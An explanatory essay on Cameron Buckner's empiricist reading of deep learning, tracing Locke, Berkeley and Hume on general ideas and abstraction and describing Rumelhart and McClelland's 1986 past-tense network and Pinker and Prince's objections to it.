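# Deep learning as a revival of empiricist theories of abstraction

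## What the empiricist reading of deep learning claims

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large artificial neural networks on data. It underlies current systems for recognising images, playing games and producing text. The empiricist reading of deep learning, a position in the philosophy of mind, holds that these networks form general categories, such as chair or triangle, from particular examples, without anyone having programmed the categories in. John Locke (1632–1704) and David Hume (1711–1776) thought that human minds form general ideas in much the same way. If the parallel holds, the networks are evidence in a dispute over innate ideas that goes back to Plato.

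The main advocate of this reading is Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Florida. He first argued in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) that one kind of image-recognising network performs an operation that Locke and Hume needed but could not explain. His book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) extends the argument to memory, imagination, attention and social understanding. He concludes there that recent results "substantially increase the plausibility" of the view that rational thought needs no innate theories or concepts, whether in humans, many other animals or machines.

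### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of many simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the units to neurons and the weights to the effects of synapses, the junctions between neurons. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

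output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is an adjustable constant. One common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The units are arranged in layers, and a network is "deep" if it has many layers. For example, the brightness values of a photograph enter the first layer, each layer feeds the next, and the last layer outputs an answer, such as a score for each category on a list.

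Before training, the weights are random and the answers are worthless. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far an answer lies from the right one. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and it moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

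Here L is the loss and η is a small step size. Suppose a single unit has one input x = 2, one weight w = 0.5, and neither b nor f. Its output is 1. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4. The derivative is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. Real systems repeat this correction over huge numbers of examples and, in large language models, over hundreds of billions of weights. A language model's basic task is to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss is high when it gives the actual next piece a low probability.

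This procedure includes nothing specific to chairs or triangles. But engineers choose the number of layers, the pattern of connections, the loss and the data, and if the examples are labeled, people have already sorted them into categories. Empiricists and their opponents disagree about how much knowledge those choices build into the network.

### Empiricism, nativism and the blank slate

Empiricism here is the view that the mind derives its concepts from experience using general-purpose capacities. Nativism is the view that acquiring human concepts requires innate concepts, or innate learning systems for particular subjects, where "innate" means little more than "not learned". Rationalism is an older and broader tradition that treats reason, or a structure the mind brings to experience, as a source of knowledge. Descartes and Leibniz were both rationalists and nativists, so the two terms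 often appear together.

Deep learning bears on where concepts come from, which is a separate question from what justifies a belief. *In Defense of Nativism* (Margolis and Laurence, 2013) points out that the belief that humans have hands could be innate and still need support from experience, while the belief that arithmetic is incomplete needs no such support and might well not be innate.

Hardly anyone has ever believed that the mind starts as a literal blank slate, since a mind without any structure could learn nothing from experience. Popular accounts nevertheless equate empiricism with the blank slate, an image that goes back to Aristotle's wax tablet. In 1950 Alan Turing compared the child's brain to a notebook with "rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets", and in 2017 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described their Go-playing system as starting "tabula rasa".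 Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, remark that the literal definition would mean "there aren't really any empiricists". They cite the philosopher W. V. Quine, who observed that even the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". Behaviourists explained conduct by learned links between stimulus and response, but a learner needs senses, drives and reflexes before it can form such links. Locke likewise held that the mind starts without ideas but with the faculties to receive and combine them.

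Laurence and Margolis, who are nativists, restate the dispute as one about what is innate, since both sides accept some innate structure and some learning. An empiricist posits few or no innate concepts and a small number of general-purpose systems that work the same way on every subject. A nativist accepts general-purpose systems too, but adds a substantial number of innate concepts, or of innate systems that each learn about one subject. For the empiricist, the same systems produce the concept of an agent and the concept of a number, which differ because they come from different experiences. The nativist can say that they also differ because one innate system deals with agents and another with quantities.

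This restatement depends on the contrast between domain-general and domain-specific mechanisms, which Buckner explains by the range of inputs a mechanism responds to. A prey detector that reacts only to flies and controls only the darting of a tongue is domain-specific, while a memory store that can record any experience is domain-general. Many mechanisms fall in between, and how to classify them depends on how one counts inputs.

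A neural network that learns to recognise faces does not count against nativism, since a nativist can say that people learn faces too, with the help of an innate system for faces. Whether the network supports empiricism depends on the equipment it started with. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, call such equipment the acquisition base: all the unlearned psychological structures on which concept learning ultimately depends. (They now call the richer kind of base "rationalist", so "rationalism" in their recent work means roughly what other writers call nativism.) An empiricist can accept specialised systems in the adult mind, provided that general ones produced them through learning.

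### From Sutton to Fodor

Everyone accepts some innate structure, so positions differ in degree. Buckner orders them by how many innate ideas each one posits and how specialised those ideas are.

He puts an extreme reading of a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, at the empiricist end. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers wrote their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs, which helped for a while, until general methods using far more computation overtook them. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained facts about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton advised researchers to build in only methods that can discover things like "space,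 objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", rather than ways to think about them.

That list is close to the one that some developmental psychologists, including Elizabeth Spelke, regard as innate in infants. The two views conflict less directly than they seem to, because Sutton's evidence concerns what works in engineering, and evolution may have given infants knowledge that engineers do better to leave out. Sutton also let vision networks keep convolution, the reuse of the same small feature detectors across an image. Buckner doubts that the extreme reading is Sutton's own view. Sutton also doesn't count every success of scale as learning from experience. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models learn from what people did in a situation, whereas experience means acting and seeing what happens.

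At the other extreme, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that nearly every concept expressed by a single word is innate, including CARBURETOR and QUARK. He reasoned that learning a concept means framing and testing a hypothesis about what falls under it, and that a mind can frame the hypothesis only if it already has the concept. As *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) summarises this line of thought, learning anything fundamentally new is impossible. On this view, experience can only trigger concepts the mind already has. Few nativists agreed, and Fodor himself later backed away from the view. *The Building Blocks of Thought* (Laurence and Margolis, 2024) makes a book-length case for innate concepts but devotes its last part to arguing against him. Gradient descent casts doubt on Fodor's premise about learning, because it changes weights without framing hypotheses. A defender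 could answer that the architecture, with all its possible weight settings, fixes in advance everything the network can come to represent.

| Position | What is innate |
|---|---|
| Extreme reading of Sutton | A general way of learning; data and computation do the rest |
| Buckner | Several general-purpose faculties, no concepts |
| Spelke and other core knowledge theorists | A handful of broad concepts, such as object, agent, number and space |
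| Laurence and Margolis | Concepts or special learning systems for perhaps thirty subjects, including tools, disease, kinship and norms |
| Noam Chomsky's linguistics in the 1980s | Possibly hundreds of principles and parameters of grammar |
| Fodor in 1975 | Nearly every concept with a word of its own |

Placing theories of the mind on a single line from empiricism to nativism simplifies them, because a mind could have thousands of innate concepts and few special-purpose learning systems, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* also starts from radical empiricism, but it ends with massive modularity, the view that the mind consists largely of special-purpose systems.

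### Origin empiricism and the Transformation Principle

Buckner calls his own position origin empiricism. He reads the slogans of Locke and Hume as claims about where ideas come from. On this reading, faculties such as memory, imagination and attention may be innate, so long as they work on any subject and contain no ideas of their own. His proposal for a mind with several such faculties is called DoGMA, for domain-general modular architecture. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accused Hume of "cheating" when he appealed to the imagination, arguing that a thinker who explains thought by association is not entitled to use such a faculty. Buckner replies that nothing in Hume's principle ruled it out. Some critics still count any innate disposition as a retreat from empiricism. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) argues that this standard is bizarre, since Hume needed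 innate principles to explain how ideas combine.

According to Hume's Copy Principle, "all our simple ideas in their first appearance are deriv'd from simple impressions". Nativists often take this to mean that concepts duplicate sensations. Buckner proposes replacing it with a Transformation Principle, on which the mind's simple concepts first arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions". For example, one layer of a network may pool a feature detector's responses over neighbouring positions, so that the result stays the same when a shape shifts slightly. The result is derived from the image without duplicating anything in it, and the rule that produces it is not specific to any kind of object. Operations that suit only faces or animals may develop later, through learning.

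The new principle is far more permissive than the old one. A network with enough units can approximate almost any mapping from inputs to outputs, so the word "transformation" excludes very little, and what the principle rules out depends mostly on the term "domain-general". In the case of DeepMind's Go system, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that its makers had given it a procedure for searching through possible moves and had tuned parts of the network to Go before training. Buckner accepts the search procedure if it would work equally well in many other domains, but he finds the tuning more suspect. These judgments are sensible, but he makes them case by case. Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, complain that he never states his architecture formally, which makes it hard to derive predictions that could count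 against it.

### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

Arguments from deep learning to empiricism tend to run together four claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that a system can learn some concepts without innate ones. One clear case is enough, because the opposing view is that such learning cannot happen at all. The network has to pass a test on new examples, such as photographs of chairs it wasn't trained on, and someone has to check that the concept wasn't built into its architecture or data. Syntax may be such a case. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) reports that networks can learn complex features of syntax from human-like quantities of language, including features that researchers had previously considered evidence for innate structure. Such a result removes one argument that children have an innate grammar, though they still might have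 one.

A stronger claim is that networks show how a mind might form its concepts. Philosophers of science call this a "how possibly" explanation, which describes a mechanism that could produce something but leaves open whether that mechanism is the real one. Hume could not offer one. He credited the mind's choice of suitable examples to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" and thought it beyond explanation. A network replaces that faculty with steps that anyone can examine. But the explanation works only if a mind could take those steps with the kind and amount of experience that a person or an animal gets. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a critic's commentary on Buckner's book, warns that researchers who adjust the training set until they get the result they want may violate this condition.

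The claim that human minds do form concepts this way is a "how actually" explanation. Equal performance cannot establish it, since two systems may reach the same answers by different routes. In *From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2019) asks how anyone can justify drawing conclusions about the brain from a network that resembles it so little in detail. On her account, as Buckner presents it, the two must share a generic mechanism, meaning that both are instances of an abstract type of structure with certain kinds of components in certain arrangements. The wings of a bird and of an aeroplane have almost no material in common, but both get lift from their shape, so findings about lift, unlike findings about rivets, apply to both. For a network, researchers would have to name the shared structure, find it in the brain, and show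 that it produces the behaviour in both. Successful predictions about people, such as which categories they confuse, would help a great deal.

In 2018 Buckner proposed that convolutional networks and the mammalian neocortex share a generic mechanism for abstraction. He grants that networks lack bodies, developmental histories and social lives, and that the theories linking features of a network to features of a mind remain largely unknown. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* maintains that AI bears on the dispute only if AI systems learn as humans do. That condition is fair for a claim about human minds but too strict for the claim about what a system can learn, since any learner can provide evidence for the latter. Even if AI systems and humans did learn in the same way, the dispute might remain open. *The New Associationism* (2026) finds supervised learning by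 gradient descent at the centre of a remarkably wide range of AI systems, but takes no position on how much of cognition depends on domain-general mechanisms and how much on more specialised structures.

The boldest claim is that networks vindicate the historical empiricists. It requires all the evidence that the claim about human minds requires, plus textual evidence that Locke and Hume held the theory the networks support. In 2018 Buckner said he was not trying to settle what these authors meant on their own terms, and used them as a source of problems and insights. His book relies on them more heavily, so interpretation matters there. Scholars disagree on whether Hume believed in faculties. Peter Millican reads Hume's talk of faculties as shorthand for more basic operations of association, while Tamás Demeter reads Hume as treating them as something like organs of the mind, whose workings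 experiments can uncover. If Millican is right, a network with separate modules for memory and imagination could model the human mind accurately without matching Hume's theory.

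## How Locke, Berkeley and Hume explained general ideas

Locke, Hume and the Irish philosopher George Berkeley (1685–1753) agreed that people perceive only particular things. They disagreed about what is in the mind of someone who thinks about triangles in general. Locke held that the mind makes a special kind of idea for this purpose. Berkeley and Hume denied that such ideas exist and tried to explain general thought with particular ideas. Buckner takes from this debate two problems that he thinks neural networks can solve.

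### Locke on abstraction

Locke approached general ideas through language. He observed in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that everything that exists is particular, yet most words are general. He argued that no one could remember a separate name for every crow and grain of sand, and that such names would be useless because a listener who had never met the thing would not understand its name. He concluded that words become general by standing for general ideas, which the mind makes by abstraction.

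Locke illustrated abstraction with a colour in his chapter *Of Discerning, and other operations of the Mind*. Someone sees white in milk one day and in chalk or snow the next. The mind considers that appearance apart from the time, the place and whatever else came with it, "makes it a representative of all of that kind", and names it whiteness. It then uses the appearance as a standard for sorting things the person sees later.

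In his chapter *Of General Terms*, Locke begins with infancy. A child first has ideas of its nurse and its mother, which apply only to those two people. Later the child notices that many other things resemble them in shape and other qualities, and forms the idea of man, in the sense of human being. Locke wrote that children "make nothing new" in doing so, but leave out what is peculiar to each of Peter, James, Mary and Jane and keep what they all have in common. Leaving out the human shape and some other properties gives the idea of an animal, a body with life, sense and spontaneous motion. Leaving out sense and motion gives the idea of a living thing, and so on up to substance and being. Each more general idea is therefore part of the less general ones beneath it. Locke was "positive" that animals cannot abstract, since he saw no evidence that they use general words or other general signs.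 Buckner, whose empiricism extends to many animals, disagrees.

### The general idea of a triangle

Locke's most notorious example of a general idea, the triangle, comes from his chapter *Of Maxims*, where he argued against the view that general axioms are the first truths anyone knows. He observed that a child knows a stranger is not its mother long before it knows that the same thing cannot both be and not be. Particular ideas come first, and general ones take "some pains and skill" to form. The general idea of a triangle must be neither right-angled nor without a right angle, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". Locke called it "something imperfect, that cannot exist", an idea in which "some parts of several different and inconsistent ideas are put together".

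Critics have often taken Locke to mean a triangle with contradictory features. But in the last phrase he applied the word "inconsistent" to the ideas that supply the parts, and the parts themselves may be compatible. No triangle is both equilateral and right-angled, but a general idea can combine three sides, taken from an equilateral triangle, with three corners, taken from a right-angled one. "Imperfect" may just mean incomplete, since no triangle could exist with those features and no others. On this reading, the general idea is "none" of the kinds because it includes no specific shape, and "all" of them because it applies to every shape. This reading is charitable, and the critics' reading has some basis in the text, since Locke did write that the idea must *be* all and none of these.

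If Locke meant literally that the mind leaves features out, a general idea is a new idea with fewer components. Suppose a child's idea of Peter consists of two legs, speech, tallness and pale skin, and its idea of James consists of two legs, speech, shortness and dark skin. Leaving out the differences keeps two legs and speech but loses height and skin colour, although every human being has some height and some skin colour. To keep them, the child would need an extra component, "some height or other", which is already a general idea. The same problem arises with triangles. One with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and another with sides of 6, 6 and 7 have no length in common. Leaving features out works when the members of a category share an identical part, but not when they share a feature that takes a different value in each.

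Other passages suggest that the mind keeps the whole particular idea and considers only part of it. In the chapter *Simple Modes of Space*, Locke distinguished such "partial consideration" from separation. A man can consider the sun's light without its heat, he wrote, and need not think of the two as existing apart. The example of milk and chalk fits this reading well, as does Locke's remark that an idea's generality is only its capacity to represent many particulars, a relation that the mind adds to it. However, his remark about the sun comes from a discussion of whether space can be divided. He also described the idea of an animal as "a new distinct complex idea", which sounds like a separate product, so neither reading fits everything he wrote.

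### The objection from particularity

In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley attacked the view that we form abstract ideas by leaving out particular details. He said he could imagine a man with two heads, but not a man who was neither tall, short nor of middling height. Any hand or eye he imagined had to have "some particular shape and colour". He asked readers to check whether they could find Locke's general idea of a triangle in their own minds.

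Hume called Berkeley's view of general ideas one of the most valuable discoveries of recent years, and he added arguments to it. They depend on his account of what an idea is. Hume, in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), described ideas as "faint images" of impressions, his word for sensations, passions and emotions as people first have them. The combined objection of Berkeley and Hume runs as follows:

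1. Every idea is an image that copies something perceived or felt.
2. Every image is determinate. An image of a triangle, for example, has sides and angles of definite proportions.
3. A general idea of a triangle would have to represent all triangles equally, so it would have either no definite proportions or all proportions at once.
4. An image with no definite proportions is indeterminate, and an image with all proportions at once is inconsistent.
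5. Therefore there is no general idea of a triangle.

Hume gave three arguments for the second step. First, the exact length of a line is not different from the line itself, so the mind cannot separate the two. Second, every impression has a definite quantity and quality, and ideas differ from impressions only in strength, so every idea must have them too. Third, anything the mind can clearly conceive could exist, but a triangle without definite proportions could not exist, so the mind cannot clearly conceive one.

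The second step is doubtful even for images. A mental picture of a crowd may not specify the number of faces. Hume admitted that he had seen Paris but could not form an idea of it with every street in its true proportions. He could reply that such a picture is definite as far as it goes, and only seems vague because it is faint or unsteady. But an image can have definite properties and still leave details of what it represents unspecified. The lines of a stick figure have an exact thickness, but they don't show how much the person weighs. The third step overlooks this difference. A general idea of a triangle must leave the triangle's proportions unspecified, but the idea itself can still have definite properties.

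The first step matters most for Locke, because the argument applies to him only if his ideas are images. The evidence on this is mixed. He compared the understanding to a dark closet into which pictures enter from outside, and he described a child's ideas of its nurse and mother as being "like pictures". But he limited the closet comparison to objects of sight. He also included the faculty of reasoning in the idea of man, though nobody could picture it, and his most general ideas, being and substance, are no easier to picture.

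An idea of a triangle that is not an image might work like a definition, such as "a plane figure bounded by three straight lines". Berkeley pointed out that this definition leaves the size, the colour and the equality of the sides open, and concluded that no single idea fixes the meaning of the word. If Locke's ideas are not images, he could answer that whatever the mind grasps in understanding the definition is that single idea. Locke also held that two ideas can be distinct even if the mind cannot conceive one without the other. For example, nobody can conceive of motion without space, yet motion is not space. If he was right, Hume's claim that different ideas are always separable is false, and Hume's argument about the length of a line fails because it depends on that claim.

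Hume knew that some people believed in ideas of this kind, and he complained of mathematicians who claim a "pure and intellectual view" of a triangle that is neither isosceles nor scalene. The first step of his argument against them is the principle that ideas copy impressions. Buckner has replaced that principle with one on which the mind derives ideas from impressions by transforming them, and an idea derived this way need not be determinate in every way that the impressions are. So origin empiricists can reject Hume's first step. Locke did not explain what an idea is if it is not an image, or how a mind gets one from particular triangles, so they then need to explain both.

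Berkeley also asked when people do the work of abstraction, if it takes pains and skill. Adults don't notice themselves doing it, so it would have to happen in childhood. But Berkeley found it hard to believe that children must put together "numberless inconsistencies" before they can chatter about sugar-plums and rattles. This objection assumes that the work is conscious. Buckner suggests that Locke's general ideas may be subpersonal, meaning that they belong to processing the thinker is unaware of. If so, people would not find them by looking into their own thoughts, the method Berkeley proposed.

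### Berkeley on attention

Berkeley accepted that there are general ideas but denied that there are *abstract* general ideas. He argued that a particular idea becomes general when it stands for all others of the same sort. For example, a geometer showing how to cut a line in two may draw a black line one inch long. That particular line represents every line in the demonstration, so the result holds for lines of any length and colour.

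This raises the question of how a proof about one triangle can establish anything about the rest. Suppose the geometer draws an isosceles right-angled triangle and proves that its angles add up to two right angles. The usual proof is to draw a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side. The two angles between this line and the triangle's sides equal the triangle's other two angles, so together with the angle at that corner they make a straight line. Berkeley observed that the proof doesn't use the right angle or the equal sides, so it also holds for triangles without them.

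In the 1734 edition of the Principles, Berkeley conceded that one may consider a figure "merely as triangular", without attending to the particular angles or to how the sides compare. "So far he may abstract", he wrote, but this does not prove that anyone can form an inconsistent idea of a triangle. This concession is very close to Locke's partial consideration. If Locke meant only that by abstraction, the two men differed mainly over the triangle passage, but they still disagreed if he meant that the mind makes a separate, less detailed idea.

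Selective attention itself needs explaining. To attend to a figure merely as triangular, a person must be able to pick out what is triangular about it and ignore the rest, and that ability is much of what a theory of general ideas should explain. Brook (2012) raises another difficulty in *Berkeley and Proof in Geometry*, arguing that Berkeley's view of extension leaves no exact Euclidean triangles to attend to. He holds that a proof works because geometers treat the diagram as if it met Euclid's requirements, and that this convention, rather than selective attention, makes the result general.

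### Hume on general terms

Hume tried to explain in more detail what happens in the mind. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* describes the topic as the distinction between ideas that refer to one thing and ideas that refer to more than one. Hume thought this difference lay outside the idea itself. Two people could have the same image of a triangle in mind while one thought of that triangle and the other of triangles in general.

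According to Hume, people notice a resemblance among things they often meet and give them all the same name, despite their differences. With repetition they form a custom, or habit. Hearing the name then brings to mind one particular idea, with all its details, and revives the custom, which is a readiness to think of other things with the same name. These other things are present to the mind "only in power", as Hume put it, and the custom brings up one of them when a person's reasoning requires it.

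Hume illustrates this custom with a triangle. Someone hears the word "triangle", pictures an equilateral one, and asserts that the three angles of a triangle are equal to each other. This is true of the triangle they pictured, so they could not discover the mistake from that picture alone. But the word has also revived the custom of recalling other triangles, and scalene and isosceles ones "immediately crowd in upon us". Their angles are not all equal, so the person sees that the general statement is false.

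Hume held that the same mental image can serve several words. A person can use the image of an equilateral triangle to think about figures, straight-sided figures, regular figures or triangles, because each word revives a different custom. If the person asserts that all figures have three sides, the custom attached to "figure" should bring up counterexamples such as squares and circles. Before the custom is well established, the person may deliberately run through several examples as a reminder of what the word covers.

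Hume accepted that the custom sometimes fails, and he thought its failures often led to false reasoning, especially about obscure and complicated ideas. For example, someone who has rarely seen obtuse triangles may believe that the centre of the circle through a triangle's three corners always lies inside the triangle, because they can think of no exception. This is true of equilateral triangles but false of obtuse ones. Failing to think of a counterexample is therefore weak evidence that a generalization is true. Berkeley's advice to check which features the proof uses is a better safeguard, but it works only when there is a proof.

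Hume's theory also starts with people noticing a resemblance, which seems to be part of what it should explain. A red ball resembles a red cube in one way and a blue ball in another, so a person who groups the balls together seems to need the idea of shape already. Edmund Husserl later developed this objection into a regress argument. Hume answered in a note that things can resemble each other without having a part in common. Blue and green are both simple ideas, yet they resemble each other more than blue and scarlet do. Hume therefore doesn't have to find an identical ingredient in every triangle, which was the weakness of explaining general ideas by leaving out the differences between particulars. But his answer makes resemblance a basic fact, so it doesn't explain why people group things by one resemblance and not another.

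### The marble globe and the missing shade of blue

Hume explained how people can think about one aspect of a thing. Medieval philosophers had said that the mind separates a body from its shape by a "distinction of reason", even though the two cannot exist apart. Hume imagined someone who looks at a globe of white marble and at first can't separate its colour from its form. The person then sees a black marble globe and a white marble cube, and notices that the white globe resembles the black globe in shape and the cube in colour. For Hume, to consider only the white globe's shape is to think of the whole globe while keeping in view its resemblance to the black one. He wrote that someone who asks others to think of the shape without any colour "desires an impossibility".

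Hume's account makes Berkeley's idea of attention more specific, because it treats attending to an aspect of a thing as a way of comparing that thing with others. It also implies that people need experience with suitable contrasts to tell aspects apart. On this account, someone who had seen only white globes and black cubes could not learn from that experience to distinguish shape from colour, because any two objects with the same shape would also have the same colour.

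Hume thought the mind could sometimes go beyond the examples it had met. He imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone set the other shades before him in order, from darkest to lightest, the man would notice a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than any other neighbouring pair. Hume believed the man could also supply the missing shade from his own imagination. This contradicts the Copy Principle, since the man would have a simple idea without a corresponding impression. Hume admitted this, but thought the case too "particular and singular" to justify changing the principle.

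Anyone could construct similar cases for musical notes or other sensations that vary by degrees, so this one is not really singular. Besides storing copies, the man has to register how far apart the shades are and work out what would lie between two of them, much as one can fill the gap in 1, 2, 3, 5, 6. The Transformation Principle accounts for this better than the Copy Principle, because the new idea derives systematically from impressions without duplicating any of them.

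Hume's theory of general terms also needs such a power. A generalization about triangles may fail only for a kind of triangle that the thinker has never seen and so cannot remember. The imagination can combine familiar lines and angles into a new figure, just as it combines wings and horses into winged horses. But it has to choose the right figure from endless possible combinations, a task that Hume left to his "magical faculty". He noted that resemblance makes the right ideas easier to call up, and he compared the process to reciting a whole poem after hearing its first word, but he did not explain it further.

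### Four kinds of abstraction and Buckner's two problems

Buckner sorts these theories using a classification by the philosopher Christopher Gauker. Abstraction as subtraction forms a general idea by leaving out features. In abstraction as representation, which Berkeley and Hume proposed, a particular idea stands for a whole class. Gauker also finds in Locke a third method, abstraction as composition, which builds a complex category from simpler elements. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, for example, suggested that three detectors for lines and three for the corners that join them could represent a triangle in general. But lines differ in length, position and direction, so composition would still have to explain how each detector recognises a general category of its own.

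To these Buckner adds abstraction as invariance, which philosophers have used mainly for logic and mathematics. A property is invariant under a set of transformations if none of them ever changes whether a thing has it. The number of objects in a group, for instance, stays the same in whatever order one counts them. For figures on a plane, the relevant transformations include the affine ones:

T(x) = Ax + b

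Here x is a point, b shifts it, and the matrix A stretches, rotates, reflects or shears the plane without flattening it. A suitable choice of A and b turns any triangle into any other. Lengths and angles can change, but the figure always keeps three straight sides. Invariance thus gives an exact sense in which the differences between triangles do not matter, without requiring a triangle with indefinite sides.

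Everyday categories are less orderly. As Buckner notes, psychologists such as Eleanor Rosch have argued that membership in a category like chair is a matter of degree, and there may be no feature that every chair has. Even a single chair looks very different from the front, from behind and from above. Buckner therefore asks only for enough tolerance of nuisance variation to make chairs count as more similar to one another than to other things, a weaker requirement than perfect invariance.

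The first of the two problems is how a mind can form one category from exemplars whose properties are inconsistent with each other. Locke's triangle is the clearest example. An explicit definition does not help, because a learner that starts from patterns of light on the retina, or from the brightness values in a photograph, lacks the ideas of "line" and "angle" needed to apply it. Buckner proposes that the layers of a convolutional network solve the problem by gradually removing the irrelevant differences.

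Buckner's second problem is how a mind that has a category produces suitable exemplars of it to reason with. In Hume's account, custom depends on this every time it corrects a false generalization. The exemplars have to differ enough to stand for the whole class, and the thinker has to rely only on their relevant features. Definitions do not guarantee success here either. For centuries people thought Euclid's principles about parallel lines were necessarily true, until Bernhard Riemann and other nineteenth-century mathematicians described consistent geometries that violate them. Buckner thinks a system might produce exemplars by reversing the transformations that solve the first problem, going from the category back to particular cases.

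## The past-tense debate and learning by error correction

Hume explained general words by custom, a habit that forms as people hear the same name for many similar things. By the 1960s most linguists believed that habits could not explain grammar, because speakers produce forms they have never heard. The English past tense became a standard example. Children often say "went" and "came" at first, then start to say "goed" and "comed", and return to the correct forms after some years. Adults don't say "goed", so the children can't be imitating them. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko found that children could also inflect invented verbs, turning "rick" into "ricked".

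The usual explanation for errors like "goed" was that a child discovers the rule "add -ed" and at first applies it too widely. Children had to learn this rule, since other languages lack it, but many linguists thought they were born with a device for learning language. This device was supposed to test hypotheses about rules and consider only rules that a human language could have. In 1986 the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a neural network that made the same kind of errors without storing a rule. They compared it to a honeycomb, where balls of wax pressing on each other produce a regular pattern that a rule can describe, even though the wax contains no rule.

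### How the 1986 model worked

The network received the sounds of a verb and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland cut each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, counting the edge of the word as a sound. "Came" has the groups edge-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-edge. The overlaps preserve the order of the sounds. A separate unit for every possible group would have required about two billion connections, so they described the groups by phonetic features instead. For example, k-a-m has a consonant that closes off the mouth, then a vowel, then another such consonant. They used 460 feature combinations, with one input unit and one output unit for each. A separate weight connected each input unit to each output unit, and all 211,600 weights started at zero.

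An output unit added up the weights from the active input units and switched on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − θ)/T))

Here s is the sum, θ is the unit's adjustable threshold, and T sets how random the response is. The program then compared each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off when it should have been on, the program raised its weights from the active inputs by 1 and lowered its threshold by 1. If the unit was on when it should have been off, the program did the opposite. It left correct units unchanged. This procedure is a simpler relative of gradient descent and, like gradient descent, learns only from errors.

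A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how such a procedure can lead to "goed". Each pattern combines a number from 1 to 3, a number from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two numbers and swap 7 and 8, so 258 becomes 257. One exception, 147, stays 147. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the toy network on just these two patterns, and it learned both about equally well. They then trained it on all 18 patterns, 17 of which follow the rule. After ten rounds it was swapping the 7 in 147 as well, because 17 patterns shifted the shared weights towards swapping and only one shifted them the other way. Once the network rarely made mistakes on the regular patterns, they caused few further changes, and training gradually corrected the weights responsible for the errors on 147. After 500 rounds nearly every answer was right.

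Training on real verbs followed the same plan. The researchers first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. They then added 410 verbs, most of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell as soon as the new verbs arrived. For about twenty rounds the network favoured forms like "gived" over the correct ones, and then it recovered. It also reproduced some finer details of children's speech, such as a tendency to leave verbs ending in t or d unchanged.

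Rumelhart and McClelland then stopped the learning and tested the network on 86 new verbs. More than 90% of the output features were correct, but the network did less well on whole words. For 48 of the 72 new regular verbs, it produced the correct past tense with no serious competitor. For another 12 it produced both the correct form and a wrong one, for six it produced only wrong forms, and for six it gave no clear answer. Among the 14 new irregular verbs, it produced "catched" for "catch", but it also produced "wept" and "clung", which were not in its training data.

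### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*, in 1988. They praised the model for being far more explicit than most theories of child language, then attacked nearly every part of it.

Pinker and Prince first criticized how the network coded sounds, which was to represent each word as a set of three-sound groups. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same groups, so the network cannot tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" sound alike but have no group in common. The coding also makes some strange rules easy to learn. The network could learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to copy every word, but no known language forms words by reversal.

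Another objection concerned words that sound the same. The past tense of "ring" is "rang" but that of "wring" is "wrung", and a driver "braked" while a cup "broke". A network that receives only sounds must treat the members of each pair alike. Adding the verbs' meanings to the input would help, but Pinker and Prince argued that meaning isn't what determines a verb's past tense. "Come" and "get" keep their irregular past tenses in every idiom, however remote the meaning. In baseball, however, a batter "flied out", because this verb comes from the noun "fly", and verbs made from nouns are regular. Speakers seem to keep track of which word they are using and how it was formed, as well as how it sounds.

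The network also learned the past tense in isolation. The "-ed" ending sounds different in "walked", "jogged" and "patted", depending on the last sound of the verb. The same differences occur in adjectives such as "hooked", "horned" and "talented", and English plurals follow a parallel pattern in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses". General rules about neighbouring consonants explain all of these. If each ending had its own network, every network would have to learn the pattern separately.

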